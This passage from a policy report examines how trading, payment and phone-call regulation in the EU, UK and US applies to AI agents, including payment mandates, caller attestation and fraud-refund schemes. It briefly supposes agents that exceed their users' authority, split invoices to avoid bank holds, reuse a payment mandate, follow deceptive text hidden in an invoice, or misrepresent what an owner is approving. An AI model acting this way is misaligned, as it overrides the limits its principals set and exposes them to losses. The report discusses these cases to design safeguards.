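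The EU's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which has applied since January 2018, includes much of what the CFTC gave up. An investment firm that trades by algorithm must notify its national regulator and the regulator of the exchange it uses. The firm does not have to wait for approval, but its national regulator can then ask it to describe its strategies, limits and controls. Firms that trade only their own money generally need a licence if they use high-frequency techniques.

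The detailed rules also require a firm to limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages it sends. The firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders. It also needs a throttle that disables an algorithm after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The throttle resembles Osogami's limit on how many acts an agent may take before consulting a human, although the firm chooses the number and doesn't have to prove that shorter sequences are safe. A working throttle might have stopped Knight's eighth server within seconds.

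Like the American rules, these rules don't guarantee good checks. The UK kept the EU's rules after leaving the bloc. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it and passed the rest to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators found that the trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up containing 711 warnings without scrolling through them. They fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

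MiFID II also requires identifiers for algorithms. When a firm reports a trade, it must state which person or algorithm inside the firm made the investment decision, and which one was responsible for executing it. Each algorithm has a code that the firm must use consistently and never give to another algorithm. If a regulator sees a suspicious pattern, it can find out which firm and which program produced it.

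This works best when a firm writes an algorithm, tests it and uses it for months. An AI agent might devise a new strategy every morning, and the firm would have to decide whether each new strategy made the agent a new algorithm. The code also covers only algorithms inside the reporting firm. If a private customer's own agent decides to buy a share, the broker's report identifies the customer but not the agent.

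### Finding out who traded

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and then recovered. The SEC and CFTC took almost five months to publish their full findings, partly because no single record tracked an order from the customer to the exchange. The SEC had proposed an identifier for large traders about three weeks before the crash, and in late May it proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail, a record of all orders.

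The SEC's large-trader rule dates from 2011. Anyone who controls trades of at least 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or ten times as much in a month, must file a form with the SEC and receive an ID number. The SEC doesn't have to approve the trader first. The trader gives the number to every broker it uses, and the brokers keep records under it that the SEC can request. This lets the SEC connect trades that someone has spread across several brokers, each of which sees only part of the activity.

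The Consolidated Audit Trail covers small traders too. It follows each order for US shares and options from the customer to the broker and on to the exchange, including changes and cancellations. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to create it, and brokers began reporting to it in 2020. Investigators use it afterwards to reconstruct a crash or find a manipulator whose individual orders all looked normal, but it doesn't block orders.

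The trail has cost far more than planned. In 2016 the estimates for running the central database ranged from about $37 million to $55 million a year, but by the mid-2020s its annual budget was close to $250 million. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the trail's funding arrangement. The court objected that the exchanges could pass all their costs on to brokers, and that the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis.

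Critics also object to a government-supervised database of every investor's trades, which hackers might steal and officials might search without suspecting anyone in particular. The SEC agreed in 2020 to replace Social Security numbers with coded customer numbers. In February 2025 it also exempted brokers from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of individual US investors. The database is still mostly as useful to investigators, because the coded numbers let the SEC connect one person's trades at different brokers, and it can ask a broker for the name when it needs one.

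These identifiers give different information, which would become clear if 10,000 savers used the same AI agent and all the copies sold the same share at once.

| Identifier | What it refers to | What a regulator would see |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's market identifier | The broker | Orders from however many brokers the savers use |
| US large-trader ID | Whoever controls a large volume of trades | Probably nothing, unless the deployer counts as controlling the trades |
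| Customer number in the Consolidated Audit Trail | The account holder | 10,000 apparently unrelated customers |
| EU algorithm code | An algorithm inside the reporting firm | One algorithm if a broker runs the agent, and none if the savers run it |

None of these would reliably show that the agents ran on the same model. An agent identifier in the order record could, if it named the underlying system as well as the customer.

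### AI agents that trade

Regulators have so far mostly applied existing duties to AI agents. In its oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, FINRA warned brokers that agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, or reason in so many steps that nobody could trace the result. It suggested that firms monitor what their agents can access, track their actions, restrict what they may do and decide where a human must be involved. The report did not create new obligations or a register of agents.

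The CFTC's staff had likewise reminded firms in December 2024 that their duties are the same whether or not they use AI. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, told firms in May 2024 that management remains responsible for decisions made by AI tools.

US securities rules contain one identity-based requirement that could affect agents. Since 2017, brokers' employees have had to pass an exam and register with FINRA if they are mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm. The requirement applies to the human author of the program, so it is harder to apply if an agent writes its own strategy or an employee changes the strategy by typing a sentence.

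The Market Access Rule applies to agents without amendment, because it doesn't matter who or what composed the order. But order checks protect the market and the broker much better than they protect the customer from a bad decision. Suppose the owner of the heating firm has an American brokerage account and lets an agent invest $20,000 of spare cash. The broker has to stop an order for $2 million or a rapid series of duplicates. It would probably let the agent put all $20,000 into a worthless company that a fraudster had praised in an online forum, because the owner has the money and the price matches the market.

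They also can't stop 10,000 agents from selling at once if each order is small. Exchanges guard against that separately, by halting trading in a share when its price moves too far too fast. US exchanges introduced these pauses after the Flash Crash, and on 16 June 2010 one exchange halted trading in the Washington Post Company after someone entered an order incorrectly. The exchange didn't need to know who had made the mistake, or whether it was a person or a program.

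## Payments: identity checks and approval of each transaction

A broker has to check each order from a customer's trading program but doesn't have to ask the customer to approve it. European payment law requires the customer's approval for most electronic payments. A bank must also identify the heating firm's owner when the owner opens an account, and look more closely at some later transactions. An agent can easily work within those two requirements, but the approval requirement is a problem if the agent pays bills while the owner sleeps.

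### Identifying the customer

Money-laundering law requires the bank to run know-your-customer checks when the firm opens the account. The bank collects the firm's registration details and the owner's name, date of birth and address, and checks them against reliable documents. It must also identify the firm's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, which usually includes anyone with a stake of at least 25%. None of these checks concerns the agent, so the bank's file is the same whether the owner pays the bills by hand or has the agent pay them.

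Other duties depend on the transaction. Since the 1970s, US banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000. They add up what one person pays in during a day, so three deposits of $4,000 count as $12,000. An EU regulation that applies from July 2027 will require banks to identify even a one-off customer whose transaction reaches 10,000 euros. It will also ban businesses from accepting more than that in cash. Banks must also report suspicious transactions, without telling the customer.

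People can avoid a reporting threshold by keeping each transaction just below it. US law therefore forbids structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to prevent a report, even if the money was legally earned. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, withdrew $50,000 at a time to pay hush money until his bank asked about it. He then made at least 106 withdrawals of less than $10,000 each, about $952,000 in all. He pleaded guilty to structuring in 2015 and received a 15-month prison sentence. In 2017, the US Treasury's inspector general for taxes found that most of the structuring seizures in its sample involved legally earned money.

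In a structuring case, a prosecutor has to prove that someone split cash transactions to avoid a report. AI agents rarely handle cash, but the same problem of proving intent could arise with other payment limits. If a heating firm's owner tells an agent to prevent delays, and the agent learns that the bank never holds payments below 5,000 euros, it might start splitting invoices without the owner intending any evasion. A limit on the week's total would still work because it doesn't depend on anyone's intent.

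It is hard to tell how much criminal money identity checks intercept. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized less than 1% of such money, probably around 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that authorities in the EU confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits. The researcher Ronald Pol argued in 2020 that money-laundering controls affected less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost over a hundred times what authorities recovered.

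These figures are weak evidence about identity checks. Police seize money after all kinds of investigations, many of which don't start with a bank, and the total amount of criminal money is largely a guess. The estimates also leave out money that criminals kept away from banks to avoid identifying themselves. Still, it is hard to argue from these figures that identity checks stop much laundering. The checks may be more useful for AI agents because they tie an account to a person, which lets a bank apply a weekly limit and gives investigators somewhere to start.

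### One approval for one amount and one payee

The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires "strong customer authentication" for most electronic payments. The customer must prove their identity in two of three ways, with something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) or something they are (such as a fingerprint). For a payment made remotely, the EU's technical standards add a rule known as dynamic linking:

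1. The customer sees the amount and the payee.
2. The customer's approval produces a code specific to both.
3. The bank accepts the code only for that amount and that payee.
4. If either changes, the code becomes invalid.

After leaving the EU, the UK kept authentication requirements and exemptions in *Technical standards on strong customer authentication* (2020), issued by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms.

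Dynamic linking works well against a thief who intercepts a payment and substitutes another account number, because the code no longer matches. But it can delay an agent's payment when the owner isn't awake to approve it. The heating firm's owner tells the agent to pay the supplier's invoice when it arrives, then goes to bed. The invoice arrives at three in the morning and the agent enters the payment, but the supplier has to wait because nobody answers the approval request the bank sends to the owner's phone.

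The owner could have approved the payment before going to bed if the amount and the account were already known. The standards even allow one code for a batch of payments, as long as the code is specific to the total and to the listed payees. Neither option works for an invoice that hasn't arrived, because its exact amount isn't known yet.

A better solution is to put the supplier on a list of trusted payees. The owner authenticates when creating the list, and the bank may then skip authentication for payments to payees on it. This would also stop the forged invoice from the earlier example, since the fraudster's account isn't on the list and the bank would wake the owner to authenticate the payment. Two other exemptions have limits too low for an invoice of 4,000 euros. One covers remote payments of up to 30 euros, within a cumulative limit, and the other covers payments of up to 500 euros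 that the bank considers low-risk.

The owner might instead give the agent the password and access to the phone. The payment would go through, but the code would no longer show that a human had seen the amount and the payee. Customers must also protect their login details, and the bank could argue that an owner who handed them over was grossly negligent and should bear any loss.

Even an owner who is awake can approve a payment to the wrong account. If the request shows the expected 4,000 euros and a plausible name, the owner may approve it without comparing the account number with an old invoice. The code then ties the payment to the fraudster's account. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account before sending a transfer. A mismatch warning would give the owner a reason to phone the supplier.

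#### Effects on card fraud

Authentication seems to reduce card fraud. A joint report by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) put card fraud at 0.031% of the value of card payments in the first half of 2023. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, the report found less fraud among authenticated payments than among others, notably for cards. Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) notes that in 2024 card fraud was 17 times higher for payments to recipients outside the European Economic Area, where EU authentication rules may not apply.

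Thieves may prefer foreign shops anyway, so some of that difference probably has other causes. Comparisons within Europe may understate the benefit, since banks can exempt the payments they consider safest. Neither comparison is an experiment, but both suggest a benefit.

EBA (2025) reports that total fraud losses nevertheless rose from 3.5 billion euros in 2023 to 4.2 billion in 2024, although the rate stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all transactions. Authentication remained effective against the types of fraud it was designed for, but criminals increasingly manipulate people into making payments themselves. A person who believes the fraudster will complete every authentication step. An agent deceived by text hidden in an invoice creates the same problem, except that the person approving the payment may never have seen the invoice.

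### The next EU payment law

The EU is about to replace these rules with a new directive and a Payment Services Regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on both by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. The European Parliament still has to vote at second reading. The chair of its economic committee said in May that she would recommend accepting the text without amendments.

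An important question is whether agents' purchases count as merchant-initiated transactions (MITs). When a gym collects a monthly fee this way, the member doesn't need to authenticate every payment, because they approved the arrangement at the start. If the law treated an agent's purchases the same way, the agent could keep buying without the customer authenticating each payment. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, finds that the Council's text rules this out when the agent buys something at the customer's request. The customer can still give a standing mandate to the merchant itself.

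The owner of the heating firm could therefore let the usual supplier collect what the firm owes each month. But an agent that compares ten suppliers and buys from the cheapest would need a new approval or another exemption. This protects well against a manipulated agent, but it also favors merchants the customer has already chosen.

The regulation would change who pays when a check fails. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, it would extend name checks to transfers that existing rules don't cover and tie refunds to failures to verify the payee. Under certain conditions, consumers would also have a right to a refund if a fraudster deceived them by impersonating their payment firm.

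The Fine Print (2026), a legal blog, explains that technical providers would also be liable for direct losses, up to the value of each affected payment, if they failed to support authentication. A bank that relied on such a company to provide and verify authentication would need an outsourcing agreement with it. An agent's deployer might fall under the liability rule if it supplied part of the authentication, but probably not just because its agent chose the wrong pump. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that authentication would have to be free and could not depend solely on a smartphone.

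### How the card industry lets an agent pay

Companies have already built ways for agents to shop. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that all four global card schemes have launched frameworks for agents. Google has developed a protocol, AP2, that works with different payment methods. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, assumes that the shopping agent may be an attacker.

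AP2 uses mandates, which are signed records of what the customer has authorised. If the heating firm's owner wanted a replacement pump for no more than 300 euros, the agent could buy it overnight as follows:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. They contain the owner's limits and the agent's public key, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
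2. A trusted screen shows the limits to the owner, who signs. This screen must run on ordinary, predictable code, because a language model might misrepresent what the owner is approving.
3. At three in the morning, the agent finds a pump for 280 euros. The shop signs a description of the order.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for exactly that order with its private key.
5. The company that holds the owner's card details checks the payment against the owner's limits and releases a payment credential. The card network may check the mandate as well.
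6. The shop checks the order against its own offer and the owner's limits. Its payment processor checks that the credential is meant for this order.

The agent shows each party only the limits that party needs to check. A pump shop wouldn't have to learn how much the owner lets the agent spend on paint.

The weak point may be repeated use of a mandate. AP2 forbids the agent to use an open mandate for another purchase unless it has received a rejection of the previous one. A manipulated agent could ignore that rule and order two pumps from different shops, each within the limit. To prevent this, a party outside the agent has to keep track of which mandates it has used. The prototype by Wu and colleagues does this, letting an agent use each permission only once.

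AP2 also has a mode in which the owner is awake to see and sign the final order. This closely matches the EU rule that each approval covers one amount and one payee. In the overnight mode, the owner signs only the limits and the agent signs the final amount. A European bank would probably need an exemption, or a change in the law, to accept the agent's signature as the owner's approval.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, works much like the signed web requests that websites use to recognise agents, but the shop looks up the agent's key in a list that Visa keeps. The signature also shows whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay. A related service, Visa Intelligent Commerce, replaces the card number with a token. The customer sets payment instructions and confirms them with a passkey, a login tied to the customer's device. Visa can then compare the purchase with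 those instructions.

Mastercard's Agent Pay requires agents to register before they can use it. It gives them "agentic tokens", which replace the card number, can carry limits on what the agent may spend, and let the card's issuer recognise that an agent made the payment. This registration works like a private licence, since Mastercard can keep an agent out without involving any government.

| | Google's AP2 | Visa | Mastercard |
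|---|---|---|---|
| What identifies the agent | A public key in the mandate | A signature with a key that Visa lists | Registration and an agentic token |
| What records the principal's wishes | Signed purchase and payment mandates | Payment instructions confirmed with a passkey | The customer's consent and the token's limits |
| What the shop checks | The order, the mandate and the limits | The agent's signature | That it is dealing with a recognised agent |
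| What the payment side checks | The payment mandate and the credential | The token and the payment instructions | The token and its limits |
| Who bears a loss | Left to other rules; the mandates are evidence | Mainly existing card rules and law | Mainly existing card rules and law |

Existing rules work best when a stranger steals a card. In the EU, the bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment, and the customer bears at most 50 euros unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Card-network rules usually move the loss from the shop to the bank once the bank has authenticated the customer. Neither rule clearly covers an agent that had permission to spend 300 euros on a pump and bought one that doesn't fit.

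A bank may not know that an agent made a mistake, because it can see what the agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, plans a framework that would give shops, banks and card networks access to the shopper's instructions to the agent (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026).

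Better records would help decide disputes, but they wouldn't determine who pays. AP2 explains how to verify the mandates after something goes wrong, but leaves others to resolve disputes.

### Making payment firms refund scam victims

Since October 2024, UK law has required payment firms to refund most victims of authorised push payment scams, in which someone deceives a person into sending money. The sending and receiving firms normally split the cost equally. The main limits, according to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*, are that firms need not refund more than £85,000, may deduct up to £100, and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent.

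Before the rule, a victim's chance of a refund depended heavily on the bank. Payment Expert (2026) reports that firms had refunded 60% of losses by value, with a gap of 61 percentage points between the best and worst of the 14 largest banking groups.

In the first 18 months, firms refunded 88% of the money lost in claims covered by the rule, or £316 million, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, they refunded £72.6 million, the highest quarterly amount so far. Over the 18 months, they closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected only 3% because the customer had been grossly negligent. The regulator takes the low rejection rate as a sign that people haven't become much less cautious. This is weak evidence, because firms might reject few claims on this ground only because gross negligence is hard to prove.

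The 88% also leaves out many people who complained, because only 301,500 of about 438,300 claims were in scope. The data cover payments between different firms over the UK's Faster Payments system and exclude international transfers.

The scheme's effect on fraud is less certain. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal blog, an independent review linked the scheme to a £73 million fall in fraud and found that it gave firms stronger incentives to invest in prevention. The FCA and Payment Systems Regulator counted 126,000 claims in the first nine months, about 15% fewer than in the same period a year earlier. That fall didn't last, as claims rose from an average of 42,000 a quarter in those nine months to 58,400 in the latest quarter.

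Silvija Krupena of RedCompass Labs, a payments consultancy, told Payment Expert (2026) that the UK had built "an expensive refund mechanism, not a prevention system". Rojan (2026), in *APP fraud shifts focus beyond reimbursement*, also notes that the banking association UK Finance has reported growing fraud losses. The review and the critics could both be right if fraud would have grown even more without the scheme. The figures clearly show that a duty to refund gets money back to victims, but they are much less clear about how many scams it prevents.

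An agent's payments could fall outside the scheme because the rule concerns a consumer who "is deceived into sending a payment". If a forged invoice deceives an agent while its owner is asleep, the owner hasn't been deceived. A firm could argue that the owner must bear the loss, and the owner could reply that the agent was only following instructions. The regulator plans a formal consultation on the scheme in December 2026, which would be a good opportunity to settle the point.

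### What financial authorities said in 2026

British authorities have done most of the public thinking about agent payments. In March, the FCA said it would consider whether these payments need new or different regulation. Payment Expert (2026) noted that this goes beyond the FCA's usual practice of applying existing rules to new technology. In July, the UK government opened a consultation on payment law, including whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the government wants industry to lead on standards for authenticating agents but is open to legislating.

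Malcolm Dowden, an AI law specialist at Pinsent Masons, thinks the central problem is deciding when an agent's payment exceeds the authority the payer gave it. In a separate analysis, the firm finds that authentication rules designed for payments that humans start don't suit an agent that makes many payments for one person.

A review of AI in UK finance proposes to deal with this partly through identity. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes the proposal, firms should be able to verify both the person who grants authority and the agent that uses it, and consumers should be able to limit and withdraw that authority. The review doesn't propose a particular digital identity system, and warns that the market could produce several that don't work together.

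The FCA has since announced plans for a framework that covers agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Under its more immediate November guidance, firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). They should also consider whether to accept the agent's payments and what liabilities they would take on.

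The guidance could also mean that some companies deploying agents need a licence. A company may need the FCA's authorisation if its agent provides a payment service, even if the company calls itself a technology provider, but may not if the agent only explains a bank statement. The FCA can intervene if a company operates without the authorisation it needs. Licensing is an identity-based rule, although whether it applies depends on what the agent does.

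Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, was more cautious. In *Agentic Payments* (2026), it expects agents to make payments cheaper and faster, but warns that their decisions aren't always predictable or reproducible. The risks it lists include unclear liability and similar agents all acting in the same way. It adds that agent payments still have only a small share of the market.

US Senator Mark Warner asked the Treasury in June to examine how existing laws divide liability between banks and consumers when an agent errs. In the letter, which his office published in *Warner Encourages Treasury to Better Understand and Develop Rules Around Agentic AI* (2026), he also asked whether new payment systems built for agents will protect customers at least as well as existing ones.

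In October, Royal Bank of Canada decided to block other companies' personal agents from direct access to its online banking because of fraud risks, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). With a ban, the bank doesn't have to decide what each agent may do, but it still has to recognise an agent that logs in with a customer's password.

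## Phone calls and texts: verifying the caller and restricting the call

A bank can hold a doubtful payment until it reaches the owner, but a phone carrier has only seconds to decide whether to connect a call, and it can't know what the caller will say. It sees little more than the two phone numbers and which carrier passed the call along. Phone regulators have therefore worked mainly on making the caller's number trustworthy and on removing carriers that let fraudsters in. They also restrict certain calls, whoever makes them.

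The United States has tried both verifying callers and restricting calls on a large scale. Suppose the heating firm is in Ohio and its agent phones 50 American customers.

### How a carrier signs a call

For decades caller ID was easy to fake, because the network displayed whatever number the caller's equipment supplied. This "spoofing" can be harmless, since the heating firm may want customers to see its main number whichever line the agent uses. But a fraudster can also use it to make a call appear to come from the customer's bank.

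In 2019 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US phone regulator, to make carriers authenticate caller ID. Large carriers had to adopt a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN by June 2021, and many smaller ones got another year or two. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor; Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), a proposal to tighten the system, describes how it works:

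1. The agent places a call through an originating carrier, which puts the call on the network.
2. That carrier writes a short record containing the calling number, its own name and an "attestation" of A, B or C, which indicates how much it knows about the caller. It signs the record with its private key.
3. The record travels with the call through any carriers in between, along with the location of the matching public key.
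4. The customer's carrier checks the signature. It can use the attestation, among other information, to decide whether to connect the call, block it or label it as likely spam.

| Level | What the originating carrier asserts | How the heating firm might get it |
|---|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, can identify its customer, and has verified that the customer may use this number | The carrier itself assigned the number to the firm |
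| B | It put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but hasn't verified the number | The firm got the number from another company and has shown no proof |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, or can't meet the conditions for A or B | The call enters the country through an international gateway |

A carrier needs a certificate to sign calls, and it can't get one without a token from the system's administrator. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), sets the conditions for issuing and revoking these tokens.

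The customer's carrier can't tell from an A, even a correct one, whether the call is honest or whether a human is speaking. The record doesn't include the agent, and it may not identify the heating firm either. If the deployer resells phone service to a thousand firms, the originating carrier may know only the deployer.

The signature also carries through only on networks that use internet technology. If any part of the route is older, the signature is lost there and the customer's carrier receives the number without it. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) proposed requiring carriers that haven't modernised to use a substitute method on their older networks. According to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), a few carriers may be deliberately routing calls over old equipment to hide that they had signed them.

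TransNexus, which sells software against robocalls (automated calls that typically play a recorded message), publishes monthly figures on the calls its customers receive. In its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2025* (2025), only 38.2% of calls still had a signature on arrival. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) puts the share at 54.8%, the highest so far, with 33.8% of all calls carrying an A. These figures cover only calls to TransNexus customers, so national figures may differ. The *TNS 2026 Robocall Report*, by the call-analytics company TNS, cites weaknesses in how smaller carriers sign calls as one reason an A has become less trustworthy, according to a summary on the website of GSMA, the mobile operators' association.

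### Cutting off a carrier

Carriers must also file in the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public list that the FCC opened in 2021, identifying themselves and describing what they do to keep illegal calls off their networks. A carrier doesn't need approval before it files, but removal has the force of losing a licence, because other carriers may accept calls directly only from carriers on the list. *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025) describes removed carriers as "effectively disconnected from the U.S. phone network".

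The list contains over 11,000 filings, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). For most faults, the FCC first notifies the carrier and lets it correct them. If the carrier doesn't, the FCC orders it to correct them or explain itself within 14 days, and then removes it from the list if it still fails to comply. The FCC can skip a step when a filing is plainly inadequate. Some carriers had uploaded a tax document or other unrelated papers instead of their plan against robocalls.

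The FCC has removed over 1,400 filings since January 2025, including 1,203 on one day in August 2025. In September 2026 the FCC (2026) removed 14 more carriers and gave the rest of the industry two days to block their calls.

The FCC has a separate power to order blocking. TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) describes its use against a carrier that had ignored an investigation. Carriers that took calls directly from Belthrough had 30 days to stop. The FCC also removed Belthrough from the database, because ignoring the investigation broke the company's certification, made under penalty of perjury, that it would cooperate.

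The number of removals is a poor measure of how many illegal calls have stopped. In December 2024 the FCC moved against more than 2,000 filings, and STI-GA (2026) checked which of those carriers could also sign calls. It found 52 possible matches, of which only seven had lost their tokens as a result by the end of 2025. Some of the others had a second filing under an affiliate's name, and some refiled quickly with the FCC's help. In the same year, 99 carriers lost their tokens for not paying their fees. Many of the removed filings may have belonged to carriers with little or no traffic.

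People behind a removed carrier can also return under another name. The FCC says One Owl Telecom shared staff, network addresses and customers with two companies that had already received orders to stop. The FCC is also looking into "dummy" filings, which go unused until a removed carrier needs a new name.

One remedy under consideration is a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay a penalty if the carrier doesn't. A removed carrier would have to persuade a bank to issue another one before it could return. Like the surety bond in Werbach's plan for AI agents, this makes a throwaway identity more expensive. The FCC also proposes to hold back suspicious new filings until it has examined them. For those carriers, registration would act as a licence at entry too.

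### Consent, calling hours and blocked numbers

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Callers generally need the recipient's consent to make such calls to a mobile phone, and FCC rules require written consent for sales calls. Telemarketers may call homes only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. local time. An automated sales message must also identify the caller and offer a way to refuse further calls. Recipients can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 for a wilful violation. If the heating firm's agent made all 50 calls without consent, the firm could owe between $25,000 and $75,000.

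In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The ruling matters most for agents that hold a conversation, because they compose each reply during the call, whereas recordings in a cloned voice were already covered as "prerecorded".

As a result, an employee of the heating firm could phone recent customers about a maintenance contract without written consent, but the agent couldn't. The rule depends on the voice used in the call rather than on who is calling, so it covers a person who plays a recording but not an agent that pays a person to read its script aloud.

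The ruling became less secure in June 2025, when the Supreme Court held, in a case about fax advertising, that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act in private lawsuits. A judge in such a lawsuit could now decide independently whether the Act covers AI voices, although it would be hard to argue that a synthetic voice isn't artificial.

A carrier can't enforce the consent rule the way a bank enforces a spending limit, because it has no record of what each customer agreed to. The recipient or the FCC has to act after the call. The carrier can, however, check the number before connecting a call. The FCC now requires every carrier along the route to block calls from numbers on a "do not originate" list, such as the number of a bank helpline that only receives calls. The carrier doesn't have to identify the caller, because no honest caller would use such a number.

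Carriers may also block calls whose pattern suggests fraud, such as thousands of very short calls from one number. They must notify the caller immediately, so that a legitimate business can object, and must let nearly all emergency calls through. The heating firm's 50 calls would probably be too few to attract attention, as would a fraudster's calls from each number if the fraudster used enough numbers.

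### The calls that imitated President Biden

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received 9,581 calls in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. The recording told Democrats to save their vote for November. The FCC's *Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024) traces the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. According to an FCC commissioner's statement, an acquaintance made the recording with publicly available software for $150.

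Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, which used the equipment of a related company, Life Corporation. Life passed calls to the carrier Lingo Telecom, which put 3,978 of them on the phone network. Recipients saw the number of a former state party official who had nothing to do with the calls. According to CyberScoop, she was running a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot.

Lingo gave all 3,978 of its calls an A. It knew its customer, Life, but had no evidence that Life could use the displayed number. It relied on a one-page form from 2021 on which Life had ticked a box saying it would identify its own customers and had a verified association with the numbers it used. Lingo first told the FCC that its equipment had assigned the A by mistake, but later said it had verified the number through its contract with Life.

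| Who | Rule | Kind of rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer | Federal ban on displaying a false number with intent to cause harm | Action-based | $6 million fine |
| Lingo | Duty to identify callers and sign their calls correctly | Identity-based | FCC proposed $2 million and settled for $1 million |
| Kramer | New Hampshire laws against voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Action-based | A jury acquitted him in June 2025 |
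| Kramer and Lingo | Federal restriction on artificial and prerecorded voices | Action-based | The FCC alleged no violation |

Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) points out that the FCC didn't use the law on artificial voices against either of them. The case is therefore weak evidence for the AI-voice ruling, which the FCC issued shortly afterwards. The FCC could fine Kramer for the false number alone, and could have done so even if a human impressionist had read the script.

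Kramer didn't place the calls himself. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the FCC still treated him as having initiated them because he wrote the script, chose the number and directed a company to transmit the message. The same reasoning would cover a principal who gives an AI agent a script and a false number. But the ban requires an intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value, so it would be harder to apply if the principal asked only for high turnout at a sale and the agent chose the false number itself.

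The identity-based rules didn't stop the calls, though they later helped investigators. According to the FCC, the false A made other carriers less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious. But an industry group that traces calls from carrier to carrier identified Lingo as the first in the chain, and Lingo named Life. On 6 February, 16 days after the calls, the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying such calls. It also told other carriers they could refuse all of Lingo's calls if Lingo didn't act within 48 hours.

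Telecompetitor's *FCC Settles Robocall Case for $1M* reports that Lingo agreed in the settlement to give an A only to numbers it had supplied and to check customers against independent records. If Lingo had followed those terms in January, Kramer's calls couldn't have carried an A. Many would probably still have gone through with a B, because carriers don't automatically block calls at that level.

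### Robocalls before and after 2021

False attestations like Lingo's are common. The FCC cites an industry estimate that 48% of illegal calls carry an A. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that falsely displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B.

Calls with an A are still less likely to be robocalls. In August 2026, TransNexus classed 1.6% of them as robocalls, compared with 3.8% at level B and 7.8% at level C. But carriers give an A to far more calls than they give a B or C. A rough calculation, multiplying each rate by the number of calls at that level, suggests that about 39% of signed robocalls carried an A. Not all robocalls are illegal, but a carrier still can't simply trust every call with an A. The ten carriers with the highest proportion of robocalls gave an A to 71% of all the calls they signed.

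Estimates of total robocalls show no clear fall since the 2021 deadline. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated that Americans received 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019, 45.9 billion in 2020, and roughly 50 to 55 billion a year from 2021 to 2024. ScamVerify, a company that tracks scam numbers, lists 29.6 billion "unwanted" calls for 2025, up 15.6% on the year before. That figure probably isn't comparable with YouMail's totals, which include wanted calls such as appointment reminders. ScamVerify nevertheless puts it in the same table as the 58.5 billion for 2019, which makes it look as if calls had halved.

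The FCC received 906,622 informal complaints about robocalls from 2020 to 2024, which In Compliance's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes as a significant decrease. People may have received fewer bad calls, or they may have stopped answering unknown numbers and given up complaining.

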